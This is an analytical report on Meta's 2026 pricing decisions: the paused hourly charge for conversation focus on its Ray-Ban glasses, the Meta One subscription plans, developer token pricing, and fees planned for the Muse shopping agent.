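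The Verge's offline test suggests that the feature has no server costs, but the 15-hour limit for Premium subscribers confused some people, who took it as a sign that it did, according to IT之家's *用户反对后，Meta智能眼镜“对话聚焦”收费计划暂缓* (2026), a Chinese news report on the dispute. Their guess was sensible, because a company has little reason to limit paying customers' use if that use costs it nothing.

Still, a product can be worth paying for even if each use costs the seller nothing. A photo editor runs on the customer's own computer, and an extra copy costs its maker almost nothing. People pay because the program is useful, and the maker needs the money to cover its development costs. Meta had spent more than six years on the research behind conversation focus. In 2020 it hired Thomas Lunner, who had worked for 20 years at the hearing-aid manufacturer Oticon and now directs Meta's research on augmented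 hearing, according to HearingTracker, a site that reviews hearing devices.

UploadVR suggested that Meta might be trying to recoup this investment. It also pointed out that game consoles, home cameras and fitness trackers often reserve some features for subscribers, though most of those features use the seller's servers.

Development costs are a reason to charge something, but they don't explain why Meta charged by the hour. The limit only stops owners from using a feature their glasses can already run. An owner who would value a fourth hour at 50 cents but doesn't want a $19.99 subscription goes without it, and Meta saves nothing. A single payment for unlimited use could have helped cover the research without this waste.

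Sellers sometimes prefer to charge by usage anyway, because they can charge only the heaviest users. Meta gave a similar defense of its charge. Its spokesperson Tyler Yee told The Verge that the company sells its glasses at "accessible prices" to reach as many people as possible, and that charging power users for more use of premium features "is how we sustain this strategy". Android Authority's *Meta hits pause on controversial smart glasses subscription plans* (2026) noted that this argument is about the cost of hardware, not servers. Printer makers similarly sell cheap printers and profit from the ink.

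The argument is coherent, and Reality Labs' losses make it believable that Meta wants more income from each pair, but this charge would have brought in very little. EssilorLuxottica reported sales of about seven million pairs in 2025 (Fadilpasic, 2026, *Get Ready To Shell Out $20 Every Month*). If 1% of those buyers had taken Premium for a year just to get more conversation focus, they would have paid Meta about $16.8 million (70,000 × $239.88) before app store commissions. If 10% had done so, they would have paid about $168 million. Reality Labs lost $4.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

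The charge therefore makes sense as a way to pay for cheap hardware mainly if it is the first of several. In *Meta Is Rethinking Subscriptions on Its Smart Glasses*, Pero (2026) also doubted that owners would get anything in return, since nobody knows whether Meta would sell glasses for less if more of their features required a subscription.

### What Meta had promised to buyers

Tom's Guide's *Meta's rate limiting its most important smart feature* compared the charge with BMW's monthly fee for heated seats. Drivers in some countries had to pay to switch on heating already installed in their cars, until BMW dropped the fee in 2023. Subscription Insider's *Meta Pauses Subscription Limits for Smart Glasses Feature After Pushback* (2026), written for companies that sell subscriptions, made the same comparison and discussed what continuing value would justify a recurring fee.

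The heating was in the car when it was sold, though, whereas Meta added conversation focus to the glasses later, in an update. This gives Meta a fair answer to some owners. Someone who bought Ray-Ban Meta glasses in June 2025 paid for a camera, speakers and an assistant, and got all of them. Meta had not yet announced conversation focus, so that buyer can't have expected it, and three free hours a month gave them more than they had paid for.

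The answer doesn't work for people who bought the glasses later. On 17 September 2025, Zuckerberg said at Connect that the feature would be "available as a software update on all the existing Ray-Ban Metas too", HearingTracker reported. Meta repeated the promise that day in its post launching sales of the second-generation glasses. Neither announcement mentioned a fee or a limit. Every built-in software feature of the glasses had been free until then, so a customer who read the post and then bought a pair to use in noisy restaurants had good reason to expect that this one would be free too.

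In *Accessibility paywall on Meta Glasses 'paused' after condemnation*, 9to5Mac accused Meta of applying a paywall retroactively and said some people had bought the glasses specifically for conversation focus. It's unclear how many did. Meta advertised the feature for the last three and a half months of 2025, including the Christmas season, so a good share of that year's seven million pairs probably went to people who could have known about it. But some of those pairs were models that don't support it, and many buyers surely wanted the camera or speakers more.

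Meta could also point out that it had released the feature only through Early Access. Anyone who tries unfinished software should expect it to change, so this is a reasonable reply to a tester who complained about losing unlimited use. But Zuckerberg was speaking to all owners and possible buyers, and he described a finished feature that was coming soon.

Meta technically kept its word, since it had promised an update but never said that the update would be free or unlimited. But it was wrong to advertise the feature while people were deciding whether to spend $379 and mention the charge for it only nine months later. It could have avoided most of this complaint by exempting glasses it had already sold from the limit.

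The charge also made Meta's other promises less valuable. The company told The Verge that the limit "currently" applied only to conversation focus, and 9to5Mac took the word to mean that other features might follow. TechRadar's *Meta just paywalled a super-useful Ray-Ban smart glasses accessibility feature* raised a similar concern, that owners could no longer trust the other features to stay free. Buyers who suspect that the best updates will come with a monthly fee should be willing to pay less for the glasses, which is a problem for Meta because it wants as many people as possible to wear them.

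### The effect on people who struggle to hear

Meta denied that it was charging disabled people for help. It said conversation focus is not an accessibility feature because it is meant for people with normal hearing. Meta also says on its help page that the feature does not "diagnose, treat, or compensate for hearing loss".

This kind of disclaimer has a legal reason. American regulators require hearing aids, including those sold over the counter, to meet performance standards, and Meta has not registered its glasses as hearing aids. The disclaimer therefore shows how Meta is prepared to sell the glasses, but it isn't good evidence of who uses them. When testers were getting the feature in January, Android Authority's *Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses can now single out a voice* (2026) already cited it as an example of how smart glasses could serve as accessibility tools.

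Meta's presentation was inconsistent. PhoneArena found conversation focus listed in the accessibility group for the glasses. A Meta product page has the heading "Designed for accessibility" and says that all Ray-Ban Meta glasses support people with reduced vision, hearing or mobility. Meta gives hands-free use as the reason, not louder voices, so the page doesn't directly contradict the disclaimer. But a customer with poor hearing could easily have concluded from it that the glasses were meant for them.

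The best evidence on whether the glasses help such people comes from a laboratory test by audiologist Steve Taddei, published by HearingTracker. He put the glasses on a mannequin and ran tests that predict how well a device works for a common type of age-related hearing loss. The obvious comparison was Nuance Audio, glasses that EssilorLuxottica sells as an over-the-counter hearing aid.

| Test (score out of 5) | Nuance Audio | Ray-Ban Meta |
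| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech in a quiet place | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Speech in a noisy place | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Handling of feedback | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Sound of the wearer's own voice | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Streamed music | Not available | 4.3 |
| Overall | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Meta's glasses earned a "B" overall, but they did poorly on speech in noise, the problem conversation focus is supposed to solve. The hearing aid did better, but still not well. Taddei was impressed by how well the microphones boosted speech from straight ahead, but found the available volume low and the settings too few to suit an individual's hearing. The conclusion was that the glasses are best for people "on the very low end of needing hearing help".

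This narrows the objection but doesn't remove it. The glasses were never a good hearing aid for people with serious hearing loss, so those people were not about to lose one. The people most likely to miss the feature were those who manage well in a quiet room but struggle to follow conversation in a restaurant. Many of them would count as having normal or nearly normal hearing, so critics can be right about whom the limit would hurt even if Meta is right about whom it designed the feature for. 9to5Mac called Meta's distinction "semantics" for much the same reason, arguing that some people struggle more than others in noisy places.

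The complaints came mainly from users and technology journalists, some of whom knew the problem at first hand. No hearing charity or disability organisation seems to have been prominent in the dispute. The Tom's Guide writer has slight hearing problems and had met hard-of-hearing users at AWE 2026, an augmented reality trade show. In July, HearingTracker added a note to its review saying that three hours might be enough for casual use, but the limit could be a real drawback for anyone wanting regular help at dinners, in meetings or on the way to work. It also warned that its value score of 4.4 out of 5 dated from before the limit.

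An hourly charge is particularly hard on these users because those with the most trouble hearing are likely to need the most hours. Meta may well be right that most owners use far less than the three free hours, but three hours may still be too few for the minority who rely on the feature. Meta could have exempted people with hearing loss, but it would have had to ask customers about their hearing, and an exemption would fit badly with its claim that the feature isn't for them.

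Comparison with Apple made Meta's position look worse. Stuff pointed out that owners of Apple's AirPods get a comparable hearing feature at no extra charge. Apple recovers the cost through the price of the earbuds, but customers know the full price before they buy and can use the feature until the batteries wear out. According to 9to5Mac, a site that covers Apple, the company has always said it doesn't seek a return on its investment in accessibility.

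### The pause on 24 July

On 24 July, US time, Meta told The Verge, "We heard the feedback so we're pausing its subscription test for now." It promised to keep conversation focus free for early testers while it worked on "a better approach". The date is inferred from IT之家's report on the statement, which appeared at 7:41 a.m. on 25 July in China, when it was still the evening of 24 July in the United States. Several outlets did not cover the news until Monday, 27 July.

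According to the same statement, some premium features of the glasses would still become "subscription-based over time". Chen quotes a spokesperson saying that Meta was "still exploring all our options for the best approach". According to Android Authority, Yee confirmed that not every premium feature would require a subscription.

Meta's use of the word "test" is a little convenient, since its June release notes presented extra conversation focus as an ordinary benefit of Premium and didn't suggest that it was an experiment. On the other hand, UploadVR had guessed on the day the news broke that Meta might be running a pricing experiment to see how the public would react, as it often had before. If so, Meta got a clear answer and lost fairly little. Later reports also tend to describe the limit as something Meta had planned, which makes it more likely that few or no owners ever reached it.

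Meta gave customer feedback as its reason for withdrawing the charge, and that is a sufficient explanation. But it also had other reasons to want the coverage to end. Pero noted that a group of employees had recently sued the company, alleging that it used AI to pick people on medical, parental and family leave for layoffs. The lawsuit made a fee on something that many people regarded as a hearing aid look worse. Bode mentioned that Meta was also trying to deal with the glasses' growing association with men who secretly film women.

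### Fewer countries after the pause

The withdrawal left some owners worse off. In June, Meta had planned to release conversation focus generally in 21 countries. In about the last week of July, it changed its help page to say that the feature is free and available through Early Access in the United States and Canada, but "may require a paid subscription in the future".

A tester in Chicago therefore went back to unlimited free use. An owner in London, who would have had three free hours a month under the June plan, now had none. In late July the release notes still listed all 21 countries, which conflicted with the help page, and some owners elsewhere may have received the feature before Meta changed its mind. The help page is probably more reliable because it matches the statement to The Verge, which mentioned only early testers.

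Meta hasn't explained why it dropped the wider release along with the charge. It may have wanted to settle the price first. The more owners who get the feature free and without a limit, the more will feel cheated if Meta charges for it later, and a new price is easier to defend on software still labeled a test.

Americans and Canadians who wanted conversation focus had to join the programme through the settings in the Meta AI app. Taddei found this the hardest part of the review, partly because Meta's assistant couldn't explain how to do it. The feature then appeared in the app within a day.

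### Glasses charges since the pause

Meta does not appear to have charged for any feature of its glasses between the pause and early December 2026. As of 24 November, its page describing the Premium plan still listed neither conversation focus nor premium device support. Meta's statement about the pause covered only conversation focus, and the company seems never to have said publicly what happened to the device support.

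Meta warns on the same page that the benefits "may change over time", so it could add glasses features to Premium again without creating a new plan. It has not said when it would do so or which features it would choose. Charging for a cloud feature would be easier to defend than charging for conversation focus, because Meta could point to costs that rise with use. It would still have to decide what to do about people who bought their glasses when the cloud feature was free.

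## Meta One goes on sale worldwide, September 2026

Meta began selling Meta One worldwide on 15 September 2026, less than eight weeks after it dropped the glasses charge. The two AI plans for individuals kept their May prices of $7.99 and $19.99 a month, though Meta renamed the cheaper one Core. Meta also added two expensive professional plans, so prices ran from $2.99 to $499 a month, as Bell (2026) reported in *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'*. According to Reuters' *Meta launches subscriptions with enhanced AI features* (2026), the service started with more than 50 features, while the apps' main functions and basic use of Meta AI remained free.

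Meta said it would soon extend Meta One to its AI glasses and to Edits, its video-editing app. By late November its help pages listed cloud storage for Edits projects in all four professional plans, but nothing for the glasses.

### The nine plans

The dollar prices below come from BIZNEWS365's *メタ、新サブスク「Meta One」開始 Instagram・WhatsApp横断でAI機能を拡張* (2026), a Japanese news report that gives the professional plans' prices as starting prices. The details of what each plan includes come from Meta's help page and, for the single-app plans, from Qureshi's *‘Meta One’ Subscriptions Launched for Instagram, Facebook, and WhatsApp* (2026).

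| Plan | Price per month | AI use it adds | What else it contains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WhatsApp Plus | $2.99 | None listed | Themes, icons, stickers, more pinned chats, scheduled backups |
| Instagram Plus | $3.99 | None listed | Fonts, notifications about who views Stories, message previews |
| Facebook Plus | $3.99 | None listed | Icons, "super reactions", more figures on short videos |
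| Core | $7.99 | More image and video generation and editing | All three Plus plans |
| Premium | $19.99 | A larger allowance for the same tools | All three Plus plans |
| Essential | From $14.99 | More images and videos for creators, more automated replies for businesses | All three Plus plans, verified badge, protection against impersonators, storage |
| Advanced | From $49.99 | A larger allowance than Essential | Essential, plus help with reach, links in posts, audience figures, some human support |
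| Expert | From $149 | A larger allowance than Advanced | Advanced with higher limits, plus custom chat themes |
| Max | From $499 | The largest allowance | Expert with higher limits, plus calls with a content adviser |

None of the nine plans lists freedom from ads as a benefit, so Meta can go on earning advertising money from its subscribers.

Essential costs $5 less than Premium, includes the same app extras, and adds a badge and three terabytes of storage. Meta aims the two plans at different customers. It doesn't sell Core or Premium to business accounts, so a shop that wants more AI images has to start with Essential. A creator may be able to choose between Essential and Premium, but Meta doesn't state on its pages which one allows more videos.

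The professional plans differ from each other mainly in quantity, and for most benefits Meta publishes the exact numbers.

| Benefit | Essential | Advanced | Expert | Max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI usage, in Meta's words | "more" | "even more" | "expanded" | "maximum" |
| Chats with a human agent per month | None listed | 1 | 5 | As many as needed |
| Other people who can use the Instagram account | None listed | 4 | 8 | 30 |
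| Instagram reels with links per month | None listed | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Facebook reels with links per month | None listed | 8 | 20 | Unlimited |
| Credits for WhatsApp broadcasts | None listed | 500 | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Cloud storage for Edits projects | 3 TB | 6 TB | 15 TB | 30 TB |

### Which benefits cost Meta computing power

Image and video generation is the clearest case of an AI service with a cost for each use, and the professional plans add two more. Meta Business Agent automatically answers a business's customers at any hour. A creator assistant on Facebook comments on how a creator's posts are performing and what they earn. Creators can start using the assistant for free and get more use of it with a plan.

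The amount of computing Meta has to provide for automated replies depends on how many customers write in, which the subscriber doesn't control. Suppose each reply costs Meta a fifth of a cent, an invented figure. A bakery that needs 50 replies a day would cost Meta about $3 a month, which the price of Essential easily covers. An online shop that needs 2,000 a day would cost Meta $120 a month, more than twice the price of Advanced. Meta would lose money on the busiest shops if it charged a flat price without a limit, so it has good reason to tie the number of replies to the plan.

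Most of the other professional benefits cost Meta little to supply. A verified badge requires an identity check and some monitoring, while a bold "Follow" button and clickable links in a business's Instagram posts cost little or nothing. Meta had kept such links out of ordinary posts for years, and now sells four a month with Advanced.

Reach also costs Meta little to provide, but the supply is limited. Advanced subscribers become easier to find in search and get the "opportunity", but no guarantee, to be featured in the Facebook feed. Each place given to a subscriber is unavailable to someone else. If every bakery in a town bought Advanced, they would all pay $49.99 a month and none would gain an advantage over the others. BGR's *Here's What You Actually Get For Your Money With A Meta One* raised a related concern in June, that the plans could become a barrier for aspiring creators who can't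 afford them. Meta now has a financial reason to reduce people's reach in order to sell subscriptions, though there is still no evidence that it has done so.

Meta tightly limits human support by plan. Advanced subscribers get one chat a month with a human agent, a service many small businesses had wanted. Expert costs another $99 and adds four more chats, along with its other increases. Max subscribers can chat with an agent whenever they need to and schedule a call with an adviser about their content every six months, so they will have paid Meta almost $3,000 before they can have a second call.

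Storage and WhatsApp broadcasts fall in between. Stored video takes up space on Meta's drives, though few subscribers will fill 30 terabytes. A broadcast costs little to send, but Meta charges businesses for many WhatsApp messages, so the included credits may reduce the fees it collects.

### Prices in India and the Emirates

Prices vary by country, and the differences support the idea that computing costs influence what Meta charges. *Meta launches new subscription with enhanced AI features and premium tools* (The News International, 2026) lists prices for the United Arab Emirates, and *Meta introduces ‘Meta One’ unified subscription model across apps* (The New Indian Express, 2026) lists them for India.

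| Plan | United States | United Arab Emirates | India |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheapest Plus plan | $2.99 | Dhs 5.99 (about $1.63) | ₹79 |
| Core | $7.99 | Dhs 22.90 (about $6.24) | ₹549 |
| Premium | $19.99 | Dhs 76.99 (about $20.96) | ₹1,950 |
| Essential | $14.99 | Dhs 46.99 (about $12.80) | ₹639 |
| Max | $499 | Dhs 1,199 (about $326) | ₹20,990 |

Among the personal plans, the discount from the American price shrinks as the AI allowance grows. In the Emirates, the cheapest plan costs 45% less than in the United States and Core costs 22% less, while Premium costs 5% more. In India, the cheapest plan costs less than a dollar and Core around $6, but Premium costs about as much as in the United States. Meta can sell a chat theme in India for whatever people there will pay, since another copy costs it nothing, but a generated video takes as much computing for an Indian customer as for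 an American one.

Competition could explain the same pattern. Google was selling its AI Pro plan in India for ₹1,950 a month in 2025, and Meta may have matched that price. Local taxes, which advertised prices in both countries usually include, also account for some of the difference. Cost explains the Max plan's price less well, because the plan has the largest AI allowance and is still less than half as expensive in India as in the United States, although much of what subscribers pay for is reach and support rather than AI.

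In the Emirates, the three Plus plans cost Dhs 21.97 if bought separately, assuming that Facebook Plus costs the same as Instagram Plus. Core costs about a dirham (25 US cents) more, so at these prices subscribers don't get the discount on the three plans that Meta promises on its help page. Core is still good value for someone who wants all three, because it includes an AI allowance for the extra dirham.

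### What happened to Thinking mode

Quartz (2026) reported that the AI plans Meta announced in May included extended reasoning, but Meta's later pages for Core and Premium no longer mention Thinking mode. The omission predates the September launch. Meta's help pages were already inconsistent in July, while the test was still running. The overview of the plans named only images and videos, but the page on AI usage still included Thinking mode.

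Reports of the launch don't mention reasoning either. They add voice effects to the listed features, along with Restyle, an Instagram tool that changes the look of a photo or video. Meta may have decided it could afford to give Thinking mode away, or it may still include it in Core but think that videos sell better. If free users still have a limit on Thinking mode and Core no longer raises it, paying won't help people who use Meta AI for difficult questions.

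### What a buyer can find out before paying

A buyer can learn the price, the app extras and the names of the AI features. Before payment, Meta shows the available benefits during sign-up, which depend on the buyer's country, linked accounts and apps. Meta also warns that some people may be able to subscribe to Premium without access to all its features.

Meta does not disclose how many images or videos each plan includes. It gives exact numbers for links, chats, terabytes and broadcast credits, but describes AI use only with words such as "more" and "expanded", which makes the plans hard to compare. Core and Essential both offer "more", and Premium and Expert both offer "expanded" use, but Expert costs more than seven times as much. Meta uses "maximum" only for the $499 plan, although Qureshi wrote that Premium comes with the maximum limits.

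Meta has a reason to avoid numbers. The computing needed for a video depends on its length and on the model, and Meta keeps changing its models. If it promised 100 videos a month and then released a better model that cost three times as much to run, it would have to lose money, withhold the model or publicly cut the number. By promising only "more", it can adjust the allowance whenever it likes. It would be fairer to publish a minimum, which Meta could exceed when it had computing to spare.

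For now, the practical way to find out is to subscribe for a month and see when the allowance runs out. At $7.99, that's a small risk for someone who also wants the app extras. It's harder to justify for a business considering Max for its automated replies without knowing whether the plan covers 1,000 or 100,000.

The pages are confusing about availability too. Two months after the launch, Meta still wrote at the top of its overview that Meta One was "in limited testing and isn't available everywhere yet", but further down that it was "becoming available globally". The Core and Premium pages carry the same testing notice. The notice is probably left over from the summer, because Meta has since announced the launch and set prices in several currencies.

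### Fifteen million "subscriptions and trials"

Meta said at the launch that it had reached 15 million subscriptions and trials. Reuters reported the figure for Meta One as a whole, while The News International reported it for Instagram Plus, Facebook Plus and WhatsApp Plus combined.

The second reading is more plausible. Meta had been selling the Plus plans in many countries since the end of May, but the AI plans were still in limited testing in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia, which together have about 35 million inhabitants. Even if 1% of them had signed up for an AI plan, a very good result for a new subscription, that would have been 350,000 subscriptions, or about 2% of the 15 million. Whichever way Meta counted, nearly all of the 15 million were probably for plans without an AI allowance.

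The number of paying customers must also be lower than 15 million, because a trial can be free. Instagram Plus came with a free first month during its test in March. BIZNEWS365 describes the figure as the total to date, so it may include people who tried a plan and cancelled. Someone who took all three Plus plans may also count three times.

If ten million of the 15 million were free trials and one in four of those became paid, Meta would have 7.5 million paid subscriptions, half the number it announced. The number of people paying would be lower still if some had several plans. These trial and conversion figures are hypothetical because Meta did not publish the number of paid subscriptions.

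Even 15 million separate customers would be only one in 240 of the roughly 3.60 billion people who used Meta's apps each day.

Still, millions of people were willing to at least try paying for apps they already had for free. Others disliked being asked to pay. *Social media users hit back at Instagram's Adam Mosseri* (Combs, 2026) reports that Mosseri, the head of Instagram, got a hostile response when he promoted Meta One in a post that week. The sign-ups are better evidence of demand than the replies, because people who are happy to pay for custom fonts rarely reply to an executive to say so.

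### Core and Premium against ChatGPT and Google's plans

Premium kept its price, which was about the same as that of ChatGPT Plus and Google AI Pro. *Meta enters consumer AI race with paid Meta One subscriptions*, an article about the May plans, noted that the $7.99 plan was cheaper than both.

That is true, but the comparison favors Meta because OpenAI and Google also had cheap plans. In January 2026, OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Go in the United States for $8 a month, and Google launched Google AI Plus there for $7.99. Core therefore costs about the same as its closest rivals. Both companies change their plans often, so these comparisons hold for the first half of 2026 and may now be outdated.

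The plans differ more in what they include than in price. In early 2026, ChatGPT Plus gave subscribers more use of OpenAI's reasoning models and tools for writing software and doing in-depth research. Google AI Pro included similar features, access to Google's Gemini models in Gmail and Google Docs, and cloud storage. Meta now describes Premium as offering more image and video generation, along with extras for three social apps. Someone who wants help with a dissertation or a spreadsheet has little reason to choose it. It better suits someone who posts AI videos on Instagram every day and would also use the Story tools, which neither rival can offer.

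Meta has no plan for individuals above $19.99, but Google does. In May, Google added a $100 version of its top plan, Google AI Ultra, according to Siegler in *Meta's Premium Branding Mess*. Both versions are called Ultra, and Siegler suggested that Google could have called the new one "Max". Meta used that name in September for its $499 plan for businesses and creators.

### Who can't buy Meta One

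Meta doesn't publish a list of countries where Meta One is available. Qureshi reported that it was rolling out "across all supported markets", which presumably just means the markets where Meta sells it. Meta tells people who don't see the plans in their apps that the plans may not be available to them yet.

It is unclear whether people in the European Union can buy the plans. Neither Meta's help pages nor the launch reports list the EU as an exception, and Meta hasn't given a reason for leaving it out. But European law could make the bundles awkward to sell there. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for very large online platforms, requires Meta to get people's consent before combining their personal data across its main services. Since 2024, Meta has let Europeans keep their Facebook and Instagram accounts separate. But it tells subscribers to put all their profiles in the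 same Accounts Center to get the benefits in every app. Europeans who keep their accounts separate might therefore pay for a bundle and be able to use only part of it. This could slow down a European launch, but it wouldn't prevent one.

Meta requires Core subscribers to be at least 18, or the age of majority where they live. It excludes some categories of profiles and Pages from the professional plans, but doesn't name them on its overview page. It also tells governments, political organisations and individual politicians not to use any of the paid benefits, and may cancel their subscriptions if they do. Meta doesn't explain this rule, but a candidate who paid for a better place in search results and feeds would be buying something close to political advertising, without the label that Meta requires on political ads in many countries.

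## Charging for agents, coding tools and access to models, July to December 2026

In July 2026, the month it dropped the glasses charge, Meta began charging software developers to use its AI models. In September it launched Muse, an AI agent with its own paid plans, and in October Zuckerberg told investors that sellers would pay a fee when Muse helps them make a sale. Through Meta One, Meta sells a larger monthly allowance to people who already use its apps, while the newer charges apply to other customers and are calculated differently.

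| What Meta sells | Who pays | Unit | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark models | Software developers | Tokens | On sale since July |
| Muse Code, a coding agent | Programmers | Tokens | Launched in beta in August |
| Muse, a personal agent | Its heavier users | $20 or $100 a month | On sale since September |
| Sales made through Muse | Shops and other sellers | A fee per sale | Planned, with no published rate |
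| Agents that answer customers | Businesses | Mainly monthly plans | On sale to some since June |
| Computing capacity | Other companies | Not announced | Under consideration |

### Developers pay by the token

Developers who build an app on another company's AI model access it through a programming interface, or API, and pay for each token of input and output. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Meta had let developers download its older Llama models for free. With the Meta Model API, it charged for access to its models for the first time, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*.

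de Paola, Treacy and Walters (2026) announced the interface on Meta's developer site on 8 July, as a public preview for developers in the United States. New customers got $20 of credit. After that, Muse Spark 1.1 cost $1.25 per million tokens of input and $4.25 per million tokens of output. Input that the model had recently processed, and didn't have to work through again, cost $0.15 per million. Meta released version 1.3 on 2 September, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported, and kept the same three prices.

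Meta charged developers for Muse Spark 1.1, though anyone could use it for free in the Meta AI app. The difference is reasonable, because a developer may pass on requests from thousands of customers, and Meta can't show those customers ads.

Meta has since opened the preview to more countries and added other models, including one that transcribes speech on Meta's servers for $0.18 an hour. By comparison, in June Meta wanted to charge the equivalent of $1.67 for each extra hour of conversation focus, which runs on the customer's glasses.

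### Muse Code and the discount for data

Muse Code is an agent that writes and edits software on a programmer's computer. Meta launched it in beta on 5 August with two tiers, according to MacRumors' *Meta's New Mac Coding Agent Costs Up to 20x Less* (2026). Programmers on the Contributor tier pay far less and let Meta use their data to improve its products. The prices below are from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page, and the speed limits are those MacRumors reported in August for version 1.2.

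| | Standard | Contributor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Million tokens of new input | $1.25 | $0.10 |
| Million tokens of repeated input | $0.15 | $0.002 |
| Million tokens of output | $4.25 | $0.20 |
| Requests per minute | 3,000 | 60 |
| Tokens per minute | 4 million | 2.1 million |
| Meta uses the data | No | Yes |

A coding agent rereads the same files at almost every step, so most of its input is repeated. Suppose an afternoon's work takes one million tokens of new input, nine million of repeated input and 200,000 of output. This costs $3.45 on the Standard tier ($1.25 for new input, $1.35 for repeated input and $0.85 for output) and about $0.16 on the Contributor tier.

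The programmer has in effect sold Meta an afternoon of code and instructions for $3.29. A student may be glad to make that trade, but a bank would probably forbid it. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, compared both rates with those of rival models. He found the Standard price close to that of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, which cost $1.50 for input and $7.50 for output. The Contributor price was lower even than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output.

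The price gap also makes it hard to work out what Meta's computing costs. The same afternoon of work uses the same chips on either tier, so either Meta loses money on contributors and considers their data worth the loss, or most of the Standard price is profit.

### Selling computing capacity

Zuckerberg said in July that other companies had offered Meta more for computing capacity than Meta had paid for it. Renting out chips would be the simplest of the transactions, since the customer would decide what to run on them. It would also protect Meta if it builds more data centres than its own products need.

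By October, though, Meta was buying capacity itself. On the earnings call of 21 October, Li named cloud services bought from other companies as one reason for Meta's rising infrastructure costs, according to *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！* (2026), an abridged and partly machine-made translation from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. This suggests that Meta had little capacity to sell, whatever buyers offered.

Zuckerberg talked more about selling finished AI services. He said that training a model is a large fixed cost, so once Meta has a leading model, it should run as much profitable work on it as possible. To do this, Meta has set up a platform for business customers under the executive CJ Desai. Zuckerberg named the API and Muse Code among the products.

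### What Muse does and what it costs

Muse is a personal agent that carries out tasks, such as booking a trip or trying to get a bill reduced, and can keep working after the user closes the app. Meta AI mainly answers questions and makes images. People write to Muse in its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp. Each user's agent has a virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in Meta's data centre, with a browser for visiting websites and filling in forms. A second program, Sentinel, checks everything Muse tries to send to the internet and can block it or ask the user first.

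Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, in September. The Associated Press reported the launch at the time as news of Tuesday 8 September (Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). A later Associated Press article put it in August (Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*), which may be a confusion with the long essay about personal agents that Zuckerberg published that month.

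Muse is free up to a limit, after which users have to pay. At the launch, Meta (2026) called it "free for most of what people need". The paid plans are Power, at $20 a month, and Maximum, at $100 a month, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. Maximum costs half the price Meta was reportedly considering in June.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the vast majority of people should be able to manage with the free tier and that power users' subscriptions help cover the cost of computing (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Meta had not cited computing costs as a reason for the Meta One plans in May.

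In October the paid plans began to include a stronger model, Muse Wonder, that free users couldn't get in the Muse app. It required the $20 or $100 plan, according to 金融界's *Meta推出付费AI模型Muse Wonder 订阅每月20或100美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. Meta had trained the model to try another approach when something goes wrong in a task like booking a restaurant, where a weaker agent might stall or keep asking the user. Power subscribers therefore also get an agent that is less likely to fail, while Core and Premium subscribers mostly get more of what everyone has.

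About 2.8 million people had reportedly downloaded the app after two weeks. Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent by 21 October. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, wrote that a quarter of them use it daily. The Chinese translation of the call has a slightly weaker claim, that about 25% use it on any given day, and these may not be the same people each day. Either way, about 2.5 million people were using it on an average day.

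Meta does not seem to have said how many of these accounts pay. PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* (2026) had asked in September whether anyone would pay.

### Following one purchase

Meta also plans to earn money from Muse by charging sellers. In April, Li mentioned commissions on agents' sales, and in September Wang told Axios that Meta was exploring income from commerce. By 24 September, a German report, *Meta setzt auf Muse* (2026), described transaction fees as part of Zuckerberg's plans. Zuckerberg confirmed the idea to investors in October, but Meta has not published a rate or a starting date. The 5% in this example is invented.

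Someone in Chicago asks Muse to find waterproof walking boots for about $200. Muse compares several shops in its browser and suggests a $200 pair. It has to ask before it buys anything, so it waits for the user to agree. It then pays with Link, a service from the payments company Stripe, which creates a single-use card number so that the shop never gets the user's real one. Link also covers the buyer if the boots arrive damaged or go missing.

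Up to this point, the purchase works as it does today, and the buyer pays $200. Under Meta's plan, the shop would then owe Meta $10. If the shop would otherwise have made $30 on the boots, the fee would take a third of its profit. The shop may also have paid Meta for the Instagram ad that first gave the buyer the idea.

The rules on when a shop owes the fee matter as much as the rate. Meta would have to decide whether Muse has "helped" with a sale when the buyer had already chosen the shop and used the agent only to fill in the address. It would also have to decide whether to refund the shop's fee when the buyer returns the goods.

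Collecting the money could be harder still. An agent that uses a shop's website as a human would can buy from a seller that has never agreed to pay Meta, so a fee probably depends on sellers signing up. Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how people's agents deal securely with those of businesses. Li expects sellers to adopt it unevenly because some don't want to give up their direct relationship with customers. Others may refuse agents altogether. The restaurant booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

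Sellers do have a reason to negotiate with Meta, because a shop that wants customers who use agents will have to deal with Meta first. *Muse Powers 70% Of Agentic Cyber Week Traffic* (Prior, 2026) reported that the security company HUMAN Security attributed about 70% of AI agents' retail activity to Muse at the peak of the online sales in late November, though agents may still account for little of all online shopping.

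### Could Muse earn more per user than Facebook?

Zuckerberg told investors that Meta earns "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American who uses its apps and that he expects Muse to exceed that over time. He based this expectation on shopping to date, which was the most common use. More than a quarter of users had tried it, and the average purchase, including travel, was above $200.

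At the hypothetical 5% fee, Meta would earn $10 on a $200 purchase. To earn an average of $300 a year per user from fees, it would need every user to make 30 such purchases. If only a quarter of users shopped through Muse, each shopper would have to make 120 purchases a year and spend $24,000. At a 10% fee, each would still have to make 60, and few households make that many $200 purchases online.

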